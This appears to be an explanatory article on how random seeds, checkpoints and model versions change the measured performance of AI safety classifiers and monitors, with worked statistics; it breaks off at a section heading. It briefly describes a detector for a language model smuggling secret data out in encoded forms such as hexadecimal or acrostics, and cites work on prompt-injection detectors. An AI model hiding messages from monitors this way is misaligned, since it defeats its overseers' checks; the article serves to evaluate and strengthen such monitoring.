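# Sensitivity of safety-classifier results to random seeds and model checkpoints, and how to show that a detection lift is robust

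## What is a detection lift, and why can it change from run to run?

A safety classifier, or detector, scores a piece of text, or the internal state of the language model handling it, as harmful or benign and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Developers run detectors alongside chat assistants and agents because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop all of them. After a flag, the operator can block the request, pass it to a human reviewer or run a second, more expensive check. The usual argument for a new detector is that it catches more attacks than an existing one or raises fewer false alarms. The size of that advantage is the detection lift. It changes when someone repeats the training with different random numbers, tests on different examples or replaces the guarded model with a newer one, so a reported lift is of little use without an estimate of how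 much it varies.

### Three kinds of detector

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential one from Meta, built by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Llama Guard takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation as input, and its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe".

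An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that takes as input the monitored model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers the model computes for each word fragment on the way to its answer. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model computes its hidden states anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe multiplies each hidden state by one learned vector of weights and averages the results.

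The third kind, the prompted classifier, needs no training. An operator gives a general-purpose language model an instruction and the text to judge. One instruction printed in *FlexGuard* (2026) requires a one-word reply, either ALLOW or REFUSE.

None of the three classifier types performs best in every comparison. Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted test error of 2.04% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.64% for the probe they selected. However, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which probes outperformed both prompted language models and the smaller guard models.

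### From a score to a flag

Inan and colleagues give "How do you buy a tiger in America?" as an example of a safe prompt. A guard model's score for a prompt is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first word of its output. Suppose the tiger question scores 0.40. Whether it is flagged depends on the threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a detector for prompts in Bangla, refuses prompts that score 0.43 or more in most of its experiments, and has a second threshold of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more. It would allow the tiger question at 0.43 but refuse it at 0.35, which would be a false alarm. A single word often causes such errors. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists "coke" for the drink and "shoot" for photography as examples.

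Some detectors have no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues' prompted classifier returns a decision directly. Guard models also return only a verdict by default, so *TWGuard* (2026), a guard model for Taiwan's linguistic context, computes a score from the probability of the first output token. For their probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold using validation data separate from the training and test examples. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

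The usual metrics all start from counts. The numbers below are invented, for a test set of 200 harmful and 800 benign items.

| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged (of 200) | 150 | 160 |
| Benign items flagged (of 800) | 40 | 40 |
| True-positive rate | 75% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. The two rates at the threshold in use make up the operating point. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 150 of 190 for the baseline. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags and all the errors. For the baseline, this is 300/(300 + 40 + 50) = 0.77. F1 depends on the ratio of harmful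 to benign items in the test set. With 8,000 benign items instead of 800 and the same two rates, the baseline's F1 would drop to 0.40.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one. If two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful item scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC summarizes ranking over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, so a lift in AUROC may not appear at the operating point. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports results in which the choice of metric changes which model looks better. Llama Guard 2 has a higher AUROC than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 (0.841 against 0.826), but at a 1% false-positive rate it catches 23.9% of harmful items, while Llama Guard 3 catches 32.0%.

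### The lift as a paired difference

The detection lift is the candidate's score on a chosen metric minus the baseline's score on the same test items. In the table, it is 5 points of true-positive rate at an equal false-positive rate, or 0.03 in F1. The 5 points are a net figure. Of 200 harmful items, for example, the candidate might catch 18 that the baseline misses and miss 8 that the baseline catches. The two agree on the other 174, so only the 26 disagreements provide evidence about the difference in detection.

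Using the same items matters because some items are hard for every detector. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may simply have had easier questions. The same gap on a single exam is better evidence that the second student is stronger. Published comparisons often do not meet this standard. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 of 82.7% for a probe on the BeaverTails dataset against 71.8% for Llama Guard 2, a figure it takes from an earlier paper. The 10.9-point difference may well be real, but without both detectors' verdicts on each item, nobody can count the disagreements or check that the two thresholds were comparable.

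Comparing detectors fairly takes as much care with thresholds as with items. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so it is not an improvement in itself. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) therefore compares probes, guard models and a prompted judge at matched false-positive rates. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input), Shire and Kim (2026) tuned the thresholds of their own detectors, left outside detectors at their default thresholds, and declined to compare F1 between the two groups.

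### What a seed controls

A seed is the number that starts a random process in a computer; the same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers. "We ran five seeds" can mean several things, since at least four different processes may depend on a seed.

*Initialization.* A neural network begins training from random weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 different starting points. Some detectors have no such randomness. Fomin fits his main probe by logistic regression with a deterministic solver, and Shire and Kim's logistic-regression detector was identical across all five of their seeds. In such cases, a standard deviation of zero across seeds results from the fitting procedure and is not evidence that the lift is robust. Llama Guard starts from the finished weights of Llama 2, so the randomness enters later.

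*Data order.* Training processes the examples in shuffled batches, and a different order produces different weights. Other random steps in training also affect the weights, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Inan and colleagues also altered their training examples at random, for instance by dropping categories from the list of forbidden content and shuffling the category numbers.

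A detection lift can change with the random split between training and test data. Inan and colleagues randomly split their dataset 3:1 into training and evaluation sets. A different seed would have put different examples in both sets.

*Sampling of the monitored model's text.* Language models usually pick each next word at random from a probability distribution. If the monitored model answered the same prompts again, its responses would read differently, so a detector that judges responses would be tested on different text. A prompted classifier may sample its verdict in the same way, and the seed for that sampling is the only one it has. Its results can also vary with the wording of its instruction, which no seed controls, so Fomin tests four versions of his judge's prompt.

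Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of these processes separately in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. On five tasks, including image recognition and sentiment classification, they varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, while holding the others fixed. The sources were data sampling, random alterations to the training examples, initialization, dropout and data order. They also repeated training 200 times with every seed fixed to measure numerical noise from the hardware and software, and separately reran the search for training settings such as the learning rate. Resampling the data changed the results most. Initialization generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as data order. None of the tasks was safety classification, so the proportions may differ there. Still, a paper that varies only the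 initialization seed may miss most of the variation.

### Two meanings of "checkpoint"

A checkpoint is a copy of the detector saved at one point in its training, and a lift can differ between two checkpoints from the same run. Shire and Kim fine-tuned their two neural detectors for two and three passes through the data and kept the checkpoint with the best validation F1 from each run.

People also call a release of the monitored model a checkpoint. "Model version" is the clearer name for a release or training stage of the language model whose inputs, outputs or hidden states the detector classifies. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) use "checkpoint" in both senses. They released 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from its own seed, and 140 intermediate states saved during five of those training runs, and they call all of them checkpoints.

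A new model version affects the three kinds of detector differently. A probe's input changes because the model's hidden states change, and if the new vectors have a different length, the old probe cannot run at all. A guard model or prompted classifier receives text with different style and content if it judges responses, but the same text as before if it judges only user prompts.

### Why one run is not enough

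The lift from a single run is a sum:

observed lift = true lift + luck of the training run + luck of the test items

If the monitored model's text is sampled again for each run, that sampling is another source of variation. You can't tell from a single lift how much each source contributes. Suppose the 5-point lift in the table came from the first training run, and four more runs of both detectors, with new seeds and the same test items, give lifts of −2, 4, 2 and 1 points. The average over the five runs is 2.0 points, so someone who stopped after the first run would have reported more than twice the average.

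The standard deviation measures how widely individual runs scatter around their average, here 2.7 points. The standard error measures how much that average would typically vary if someone repeated all five runs. It is smaller, 1.2 points, because high and low results partly cancel in an average, and it shrinks further as runs are added. A 95% confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around the estimate, here from about −1.4 to 5.4 points. If someone repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. This is a seed-level interval because it is computed from the spread across training runs. An item-level interval is computed by resampling the test items while keeping the trained detectors fixed.

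A larger difference between two models can be less certain than a smaller one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a made-up example in which one model leads another by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. The same model trails by 2.7 points on a multilingual test, but that interval includes zero, running from −6.1 to 0.7.

More training runs don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of test items, because every run is scored on the same items. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if both models are deterministic and get the same scores on every rerun, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5, so another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

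### Three claims that one number may stand for

"Our detector beats the baseline by 5 points" can be a claim about one trained detector, about the procedure used to train it, or about how well that procedure works on other models.

The claim *this trained detector is better* compares two fixed sets of weights. An operator who is about to install one of them needs this claim. Training seeds don't matter here because nobody will train the detector again. The evaluation has to vary the test items, and also the monitored model's text if the detector judges responses.

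Most papers that propose a training method claim that the method itself is better. Supporting that claim requires training both detectors repeatedly, and varying the data split as well where possible. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained the same neural network 100,000 times for each of seven text-labelling tasks, changing only the seed. They divided the results into two groups and compared models across the groups as though they came from different methods. A standard significance test with a 5% error rate found a difference in 10.7% to 34.5% of the comparisons, depending on the task. The test guards against luck in the test items, and one trained model often was better than the other, so the test was not at fault. The mistake would be to credit the method, which was the same for both groups. These networks were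 older and smaller than today's guard models, so the percentages should not be carried over, but the same reasoning applies to any detector whose training involves chance.

Testing whether a method stays better on other model versions requires varying the monitored model, because a hundred seeds on one version still cover only that version. Fomin repeated his main experiment on four monitored models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, measuring how far a probe's AUROC falls when the test data come from sources absent from its training. It fell on all four, by 8.0 to 16.5 points, so the largest drop was about twice the smallest. A lift could also vary in size while keeping its direction, or it could change sign, and results from one monitored model cannot show which.

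## How much do results change when only the detector's seed changes?

How much results change depends on the metric and the test data. In four papers from 2026 that trained detectors more than once, a new seed usually changed AUROC by a few thousandths or less. The false-positive rate at a fixed threshold varied much more. Its standard deviation across seeds was a third of its mean in one experiment, and 20 percentage points in another that tested on legal text unlike the training data. A lift in AUROC may therefore persist across seeds even when a reduction in the false-positive rate does not.

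### Steady AUROC, unsteady false alarms

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads the monitored model's hidden states as the model writes a response. The detector matches each hidden state to the nearest of 800 learned patterns, together called a codebook. A small neural network then combines the matches with the hidden states and gives two scores, one for the completed response and one updated after every word fragment.

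They trained this network with three seeds (42, 43 and 44) for each combination of three monitored models and two sets of labelled responses, WildGuard and S-Eval. The seed controlled the split between training and validation data and the random steps of training. The test set and the threshold of 0.5 stayed the same. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the three runs for completed responses on two of the monitored models. The last column converts the false-positive rates into counts.

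| Monitored model and data | AUROC | F1 | False-positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 0.9753 ± 0.0009 | 0.838 ± 0.004 | 3.5% ± 1.3 | 51 ± 18 of 1,441 |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 0.9837 ± 0.0008 | 0.930 ± 0.011 | 6.1% ± 2.8 | 28 ± 13 of 467 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 0.9738 ± 0.0016 | 0.791 ± 0.005 | 3.7% ± 0.4 | 56 ± 6 of 1,519 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 0.9947 ± 0.0003 | 0.958 ± 0.008 | 2.7% ± 0.2 | 15 ± 1 of 547 |

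On the two Qwen rows, AUROC hardly changes between seeds, but the number of false alarms varies by a third or more. The paper's main results come from seed 42 alone. For Qwen3-8B on WildGuard, that run had a false-positive rate of 5.0%, or about 72 false alarms. The three runs average 3.5%, so the other two must average about 2.8%, or 40 false alarms. The main results therefore include nearly twice as many false alarms as the other two runs had on average.

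The seed can also change which detector scores higher. Garg and colleagues compare TRACE with Kelp, an earlier detector that also reads hidden states during generation. With seed 42, TRACE has the higher F1 for the running score in five of six comparisons. The exception is InternLM3-8B on WildGuard, where TRACE scores 0.734 and Kelp 0.735. Over three seeds, TRACE averages 0.745 there, with a standard deviation of 0.015, which would put it ahead by about 0.010. Neither difference is good evidence that one detector is better, especially because the table of repeated runs covers only TRACE and doesn't show how much Kelp's score varies.

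These deviations probably understate the full effect of retraining. All three runs share the same training settings and the same codebook and encoder (the component that prepares hidden states for matching), both trained with seed 42. The network that changed between runs holds about 2.2 million of the detector's roughly 22 million values. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the table measures variation with a fixed representation, not across the full pipeline. A standard deviation from three runs is also a rough estimate. If the results are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the reported one.

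### When one point of F1 is a lot

Guard models have more weights to train than a probe, but their F1 can be fairly steady. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 into a guard model called ARBITER. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Before giving its verdict, ARBITER writes a short case for reading the prompt as safe, another for reading it as unsafe, and a comparison of the two.

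Islam and colleagues trained ARBITER separately on three datasets (AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat), using seeds 32, 42 and 52 for each, and tested every trained model on all three test sets. Across the nine combinations of training and test set, the standard deviation of F1 for the safe-or-unsafe verdict ranges from 0.10 to 1.08 points. ARBITER also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe, and the standard deviations for that task reach 2.32 points. Islam and colleagues conclude that ARBITER is stable across seeds.

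That is fair for most purposes, but some of the claimed lifts are smaller than the deviations. ARBITER averages 89.10 on WildGuardMix, with a deviation of 0.20, while the next-best model, GuardReasoner-8B, scores 89.02. On ToxicChat it averages 82.30, with a deviation of 0.39, while ToxicChat-T5-Large scores 82.21. Where the paper tests the effect of removing parts of the method, it lists the complete ARBITER at 88.87 on WildGuardMix and 82.16 on ToxicChat, below the rival's score in each case. The deviations are too small to cast doubt on larger lifts. For example, when tested on WildGuardMix, the ToxicChat version of ARBITER beats its closest listed rival trained on the same data by 5.9 points.

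### Probes that barely move

Linear probes have the smallest spreads. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on hidden states to detect a model that is smuggling out secret data in encoded form, such as hexadecimal code or acrostics, in which the first letters spell a message. They trained the probe on eight families of encoding and tested it on a ninth, repeating this so that each family was tested once. The AUROC, averaged over the nine tests, was as follows.

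| Seed | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.9805 | 0.9980 | 0.9996 |
| 123 | 0.9785 | 0.9971 | 0.9997 |
| 456 | 0.9675 | 0.9958 | 0.9997 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.0130 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 |

Revankar and colleagues report that no standard deviation exceeds 0.006. For Mistral-7B, that figure matches a formula that divides by the number of runs. Dividing by one less than that number, as is usual when estimating spread from a few runs, gives 0.007. They also compared the learned weights between seeds and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction.

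The scores near 1 leave little room for variation, so the table can't show that linear probes are steady on hard problems. The spread is largest for Mistral-7B, the only model whose scores are clearly below 1. On that model, the probe also raises false alarms on 17% to 22% of harmless requests that involve encoding, depending on the seed. The test has only 46 such requests, so this range is a difference of about two requests.

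### How thresholds can jump while F1 stays put

PIDS-Bench, which covers prompt-injection detectors, has the widest range of results. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts, with five seeds each. One is a logistic regression on word and word-pair frequencies. The other two, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, are small pretrained language models fine-tuned as classifiers. The researchers kept the data split fixed, so the seeds controlled only the random steps of training.

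They tested the detectors on 3,918 prompts resembling the training data and on several harder sets. One of the harder sets contains 1,472 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with attacks, on subjects such as security and prompt design. Of these, 872 come from public collections and 600 were written for the benchmark. Another set contains reformatted prompts, such as prompts wrapped in the structured text that software tools exchange. The results below use a threshold of 0.5.

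| Metric | Logistic regression | DistilBERT | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ordinary test set | 0.9941 | 0.9974 ± 0.0002 | 0.9983 ± 0.0004 |
| F1, ordinary test set | 0.966 | 0.983 ± 0.002 | 0.988 ± 0.001 |
| False-positive rate, ordinary test set | 5.1% | 2.5% ± 0.5 | 1.2% ± 0.1 |
| False-positive rate, security-related prompts | 40.9% | 47.0% ± 8.2 | 38.3% ± 4.7 |
| False-positive rate, reformatted prompts | 79.2% | 78.3% ± 9.6 | 81.1% ± 6.2 |

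Suppose someone trained DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 once each and compared them. On ordinary data, DeBERTa-v3's F1 is 0.005 higher on average, and the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.002, so the order would rarely change. On the security-related prompts, DeBERTa-v3's false-positive rate is 8.8 points lower on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 9.5 points. If the runs are independent and roughly normal, DistilBERT would have the lower false-positive rate in about 18% of such comparisons.

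Shire and Kim also tuned a threshold for each run, trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and keeping the one with the highest F1 on validation data. For DeBERTa-v3, the five seeds gave thresholds of 0.010, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. DistilBERT's thresholds ranged from 0.112 to 0.664, while the logistic regression's was 0.518 every time.

The selected threshold can vary this widely because many thresholds perform almost equally well, so one or two validation prompts can determine which is chosen. Fine-tuned classifiers tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1. In one DeBERTa-v3 run, 62.8% of the security-related prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Only about 5%, or 75 prompts, fell in between, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 could change the false-positive rate by no more than about 5 points. F1 is also nearly flat over that range.

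For each of the two neural detectors, Shire and Kim report the same average F1 and the same deviation, to four decimal places, at the fixed threshold of 0.5 as at the tuned thresholds. This exact agreement is surprising because tuning moved one run's threshold from 0.5 to 0.010, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. Their sweep over all thresholds is better evidence that F1 barely depends on the threshold.

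The unstable thresholds are not the main cause of the unstable false-positive rates either. On the 872 security-related prompts from public collections, DeBERTa-v3's false-positive rate is 31.4% ± 5.3 at a threshold of 0.5 and 32.8% ± 6.4 at the tuned thresholds, so tuning hardly changes the spread. Shire and Kim then picked, for each run, the threshold that gave the fewest false positives on these prompts while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above. Even with these thresholds, the rates ranged from 15.0% to 31.1% for DeBERTa-v3 and from 12.3% to 38.8% for DistilBERT, because the seed changes which harmless prompts get a high score.

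### Why AUROC misses these changes

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if all the scores shift but their order doesn't change. For example, one training run might give two harmful items scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign items 0.4 and 0.1, while a second run gives the harmful items 0.95 and 0.8 and the benign ones 0.6 and 0.2. AUROC is 1 in both runs because every harmful item scores higher than every benign one. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the false-positive rate rises from zero in the first run to 50% in the second.

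Even when the order of scores does change, AUROC averages the effect over all benign items, because it equals 1 minus the average share of harmful items that a benign item outscores. In the TRACE experiment with Qwen3-8B and WildGuard, about 30 more of the 1,441 safe responses (2%) crossed the threshold with seed 42 than in the other runs. If each of those 30 overtook a tenth of the harmful responses, AUROC would fall by only 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002, while false alarms would rise by three quarters.

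F1 can hide the same change when false alarms and missed attacks move in opposite directions. If a detector's scores are slightly lower, it misses more attacks but raises fewer false alarms, and F1 may stay the same. In the TRACE runs on Qwen3-8B and WildGuard, F1 has a standard deviation of only 0.004.

How much results vary between seeds also depends on the test data. Papers often report AUROC on data that resemble the training set, where different runs of a detector mostly agree. A stable AUROC on such data is not evidence about false positives on harder prompts, so an improvement in false-positive rate needs its own repeated runs.

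### What makes the spread larger

How much the seed changes results depends first on the training method. A regularized logistic regression has a single best solution for given data, and a solver that converges finds it from any starting point. This explains the zero spread across seeds in PIDS-Bench. Neural networks have many solutions that fit the training data about equally well, and the seed influences which one training reaches.

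A logistic regression's results can still vary between seeds if the seed controls something other than the fit. The MIRAGE probe is also a logistic regression, yet its AUROC differs between seeds, so the seeds presumably changed the examples or how they were split.

Results usually vary more between seeds when the test data are unfamiliar. Two models that make the same predictions on the training data can classify other inputs quite differently, because training didn't constrain their predictions on those inputs. Shire and Kim tested DistilBERT on prompts from four specialized fields, with 250 harmless prompts and 250 attacks in each. Its false-positive rate was 0.2% ± 0.2 on medical text but 25.4% ± 19.8 on legal text. On prompts about computer code, it detected 43.5% ± 15.1 of the attacks. Depending on the seed, a single run might have made the detector look usable or hopeless on legal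 text.

The logistic regression had almost the same false-positive rate on legal text, 25.2%, and the rate did not vary across seeds. A small spread across seeds doesn't show that a detector is good, because a detector can perform equally badly with every seed.

ARBITER shows a weaker version of the same effect. The standard deviation of its F1 averages 0.30 points when the training and test sets come from the same dataset and 0.55 when they don't. The pattern has exceptions, though, and the smallest deviation (0.10) came from training on WildGuardMix and testing on AEGIS2.0.

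Small training sets are a plausible third cause, because more solutions fit a smaller set of examples, but the evidence is weak. ARBITER's deviations are largest on average for the version trained on ToxicChat, the smallest of its three datasets, but the datasets also differ in content and in their share of harmful prompts, so size may not be the reason. MIRAGE's probe, by contrast, learned from only 100 to 200 examples per encoding family and hardly varied, probably because encoded and ordinary responses were so easy to tell apart. Difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the number of examples. In TRACE, too, the AUROC deviations tend to be smallest where AUROC is highest.

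### Seeds compared with other choices

The seed often matters much less than the detector's design. Revankar and colleagues rescale the hidden states in two steps before passing them to the probe. With both steps, the probe raised no false alarms on 1,489 ordinary responses. Without either one, it flagged between 83% and 97% of them. The encoding used in the test also mattered far more than the seed. On Mistral-7B with seed 42, AUROC was 1.000 for hexadecimal code and 0.762 for messages hidden in a paraphrased story, whereas changing the seed moved the average by at most 0.013.

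The training data have a similar influence on ARBITER. Its average F1 on the AEGIS2.0 test set is 87.2 after training on AEGIS2.0, 81.9 after WildGuardMix and 78.9 after ToxicChat. The base model can matter even more. When Islam and colleagues repeated the ToxicChat training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 on AEGIS2.0 was 60.2, about 20 points below the score they list for the 8-billion-parameter version.

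The effects of smaller design choices are harder to separate from seed noise. ARBITER's training objective sums six terms, and Islam and colleagues varied the weight of one term at a time. F1 on development data ranged from 87.0 to 88.7, and they conclude that the exact weights matter little. Some of that range may be seed noise, since the standard deviation across seeds is 0.31 points on the AEGIS2.0 test set, and the gap between the highest and lowest of about 30 results is larger than the typical gap between two of them.

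In TRACE, comparing score differences with the variation across seeds changes a conclusion. On WildGuard with Qwen3-8B, a version that uses only the hidden states has an F1 of 0.836 for completed responses and 0.844 for the running score. The full version, which adds the matched patterns, has 0.835 and 0.837. The deviations across seeds are 0.004 and 0.006, so these runs give no reason to think the patterns improve or worsen detection. Garg and colleagues therefore justify the patterns by their use in editing the model's hidden states and reviewing decisions. By contrast, a version that uses only the patterns loses about 0.11 in F1 when training omits the term that separates harmful patterns from safe ones, which is too large a drop to be explained by the measured seed noise.

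Repeated runs are still necessary. The spread across seeds matters relative to the claimed lift, which is often a point or less. If both detectors use the same data and base model, the largest sources of variation affect both equally and cancel out of the difference, but the effects of the seed remain.

### A fixed seed does not guarantee identical numbers

Someone who reruns published code with the same seed may still get slightly different results. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (10,000 − 10,000) + 1 gives 1, but 10,000 + (−10,000 + 1) gives 0 because −9,999 is rounded to −10,000.

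Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which they combine the parts can differ between runs, hardware models and software versions. The number formats common in AI make the rounding coarser. TRACE, for example, does much of its training arithmetic in bfloat16, which has between two and three significant digits, and uses a more precise format for sensitive steps such as the running risk score.

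During training, these errors can grow because each update starts from the result of the last one, so a tiny early difference can lead to noticeably different final weights. After training, the detector's weights are fixed, but a probe's input is the monitored model's hidden states, which can differ slightly for the same prompt when it runs on another processor or is processed together with other prompts. This changes the verdict only if the score is very close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a prompt that scores 0.4999 on one machine and 0.5001 on another is flagged only on the second.

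Shire and Kim limited the problem by fixing the version of every software library and training all their detectors on one type of processor. This makes results easier to reproduce, but the order of addition in parallel sums can still vary. Most machine-learning libraries have a deterministic mode that fixes the order for many operations, though it usually runs more slowly. Researchers can also measure the noise by training several times with every seed fixed, as Bouthillier and colleagues did. If those runs differ by 0.2 points of F1, a 0.2-point difference between two seeds could come from this noise alone.

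### Equal accuracy, different flags

Averages can also be steady while individual decisions are not. The table below shows invented verdicts from two training runs of the same detector.

| Prompt | Correct label | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | flag | flag |
| 2 | harmful | flag | allow |
| 3 | harmful | allow | flag |
| 4 | benign | flag | allow |
| 5 | benign | allow | flag |
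| 6 | benign | allow | allow |

Both runs classify four of the six prompts correctly, with the same true-positive rate (67%) and the same false-positive rate (33%). Every metric in an ordinary results table would be identical, yet the runs give different verdicts on four of the six prompts. The share of items on which two detectors differ is called their pairwise disagreement, which is 67% here.

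Two runs' error rates limit how many items they can disagree on but don't determine the exact number. If the runs have false-positive rates of 5% and 3%, they must disagree on at least 2% of the benign items, and could disagree on as many as 8% if they share no false positives. For TRACE on Qwen3-8B and WildGuard, the seed-42 run and at least one of the others must disagree on at least about 30 safe responses. The actual number could be several times higher, and finding it would require each run's verdicts on the individual items.

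With more than two runs, one can average the disagreement over all pairs. Five runs make ten pairs. If two of the five runs flag an item, 2 × 3 = 6 of the ten pairs disagree about it. If all five flag it, no pairs disagree. More generally, if a share *p* of all possible training runs would flag an item, two random runs disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is highest, at 50%, for items that half of the runs would flag.

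Some studies instead count every item on which at least two runs differ. This count grows with the number of runs. If 10% of runs would flag an item, two runs will disagree on it 18% of the time. The chance of at least one disagreement is 41% among five runs and 88% among twenty. A statement such as "one decision in five depends on the seed" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

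In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez and colleagues (2024) compared toxic-text classifiers that performed about equally well on average but differed in choices such as the seed. These classifiers gave conflicting predictions on the same content. The amount of conflict varied with the social group the content concerned, so some people were more exposed to arbitrary decisions than others. The classifiers also conflicted on texts that human annotators had labeled unanimously, so ambiguity does not explain all of the conflicts.

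Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) studied the same question for language models more generally in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. They measured the variance of accuracy and F1, and also consistency, the stability of individual predictions from one training run to another. They found that both the scores and the individual predictions varied substantially on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tasks. Their tasks did not include safety classification, but anyone who trains a detector with several seeds can compute consistency from the saved verdicts of each run alone.

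The share of verdicts that change between seeds matters to an operator who retrains a detector every month. The new version may match the old one on every metric and still block requests that the old one allowed, and users will notice. Averaging the scores of several runs makes the verdicts steadier because random differences between runs partly cancel, but it multiplies the compute needed to check each request. The extra compute is usually acceptable for a small probe but much less so for a guard model with billions of parameters.

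Disagreement between runs also affects how to interpret a lift. In the example from the previous section, the candidate and the baseline disagreed on 26 of 200 harmful items. If two baseline runs that differ only in seed disagree on 20 of the same 200 items, most of the 26 disagreements could come from the seed rather than from the difference between the methods.

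## What if the outputs being classified also vary?

A detector's results can change even when nobody retrains it, because the model whose outputs it classifies also relies on random numbers. Many safety studies score fresh outputs of a model with one fixed classifier and report the share flagged as unsafe. That share can change with the generation seed, which controls the random choices the model makes while it writes a response or draws an image. It can also change with the training seed, which in these studies is the seed used to train the monitored model, not the detector.

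When a detector is retrained and tested on the same outputs, the correct labels stay the same, so any changed verdict comes from the detector. Newly generated outputs can have different correct labels. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request on one try and comply on the next, and a detector that flags only the second response is right both times.

The fixed detector still makes errors, and they distort the measured change:

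flagged share = true-positive rate × harmful share + false-positive rate × harmless share

Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 10% of the outputs are harmful, it flags 12.5% of all outputs. If 12% of the next batch is harmful, it flags 14.0%, so a 2-point rise in harmful outputs appears as a 1.5-point rise in flagged outputs. Generating more batches won't reveal the distortion, because the detector makes the same kinds of errors on all of them.

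### How often the verdict flips

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

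| Model | 5 seeds, temperature 0 | 5 seeds, temperature 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The paper's headline range of 18% to 28% comes from the last column, which mixes the effects of seed and temperature. The first two columns show the effect of the seed alone. Using three labels instead of two also raises the numbers. The average over the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when he counted it as full compliance.

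Some flips with the responding model at temperature zero come from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and so was not really a fixed detector. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. For Llama, this happened with only one of 643 requests.

As with retrained detectors, many verdicts can flip while the overall rate barely changes. At temperature 1.0, 207 of Llama's 876 requests changed label. Even if each of those 207 independently had a 50% chance of producing a harmful response, the overall harmful rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Flips matter more for test sets that are small or have many borderline requests. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% got their most common label fewer than 16 times out of 20.

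### Five training seeds crossed with five generation seeds

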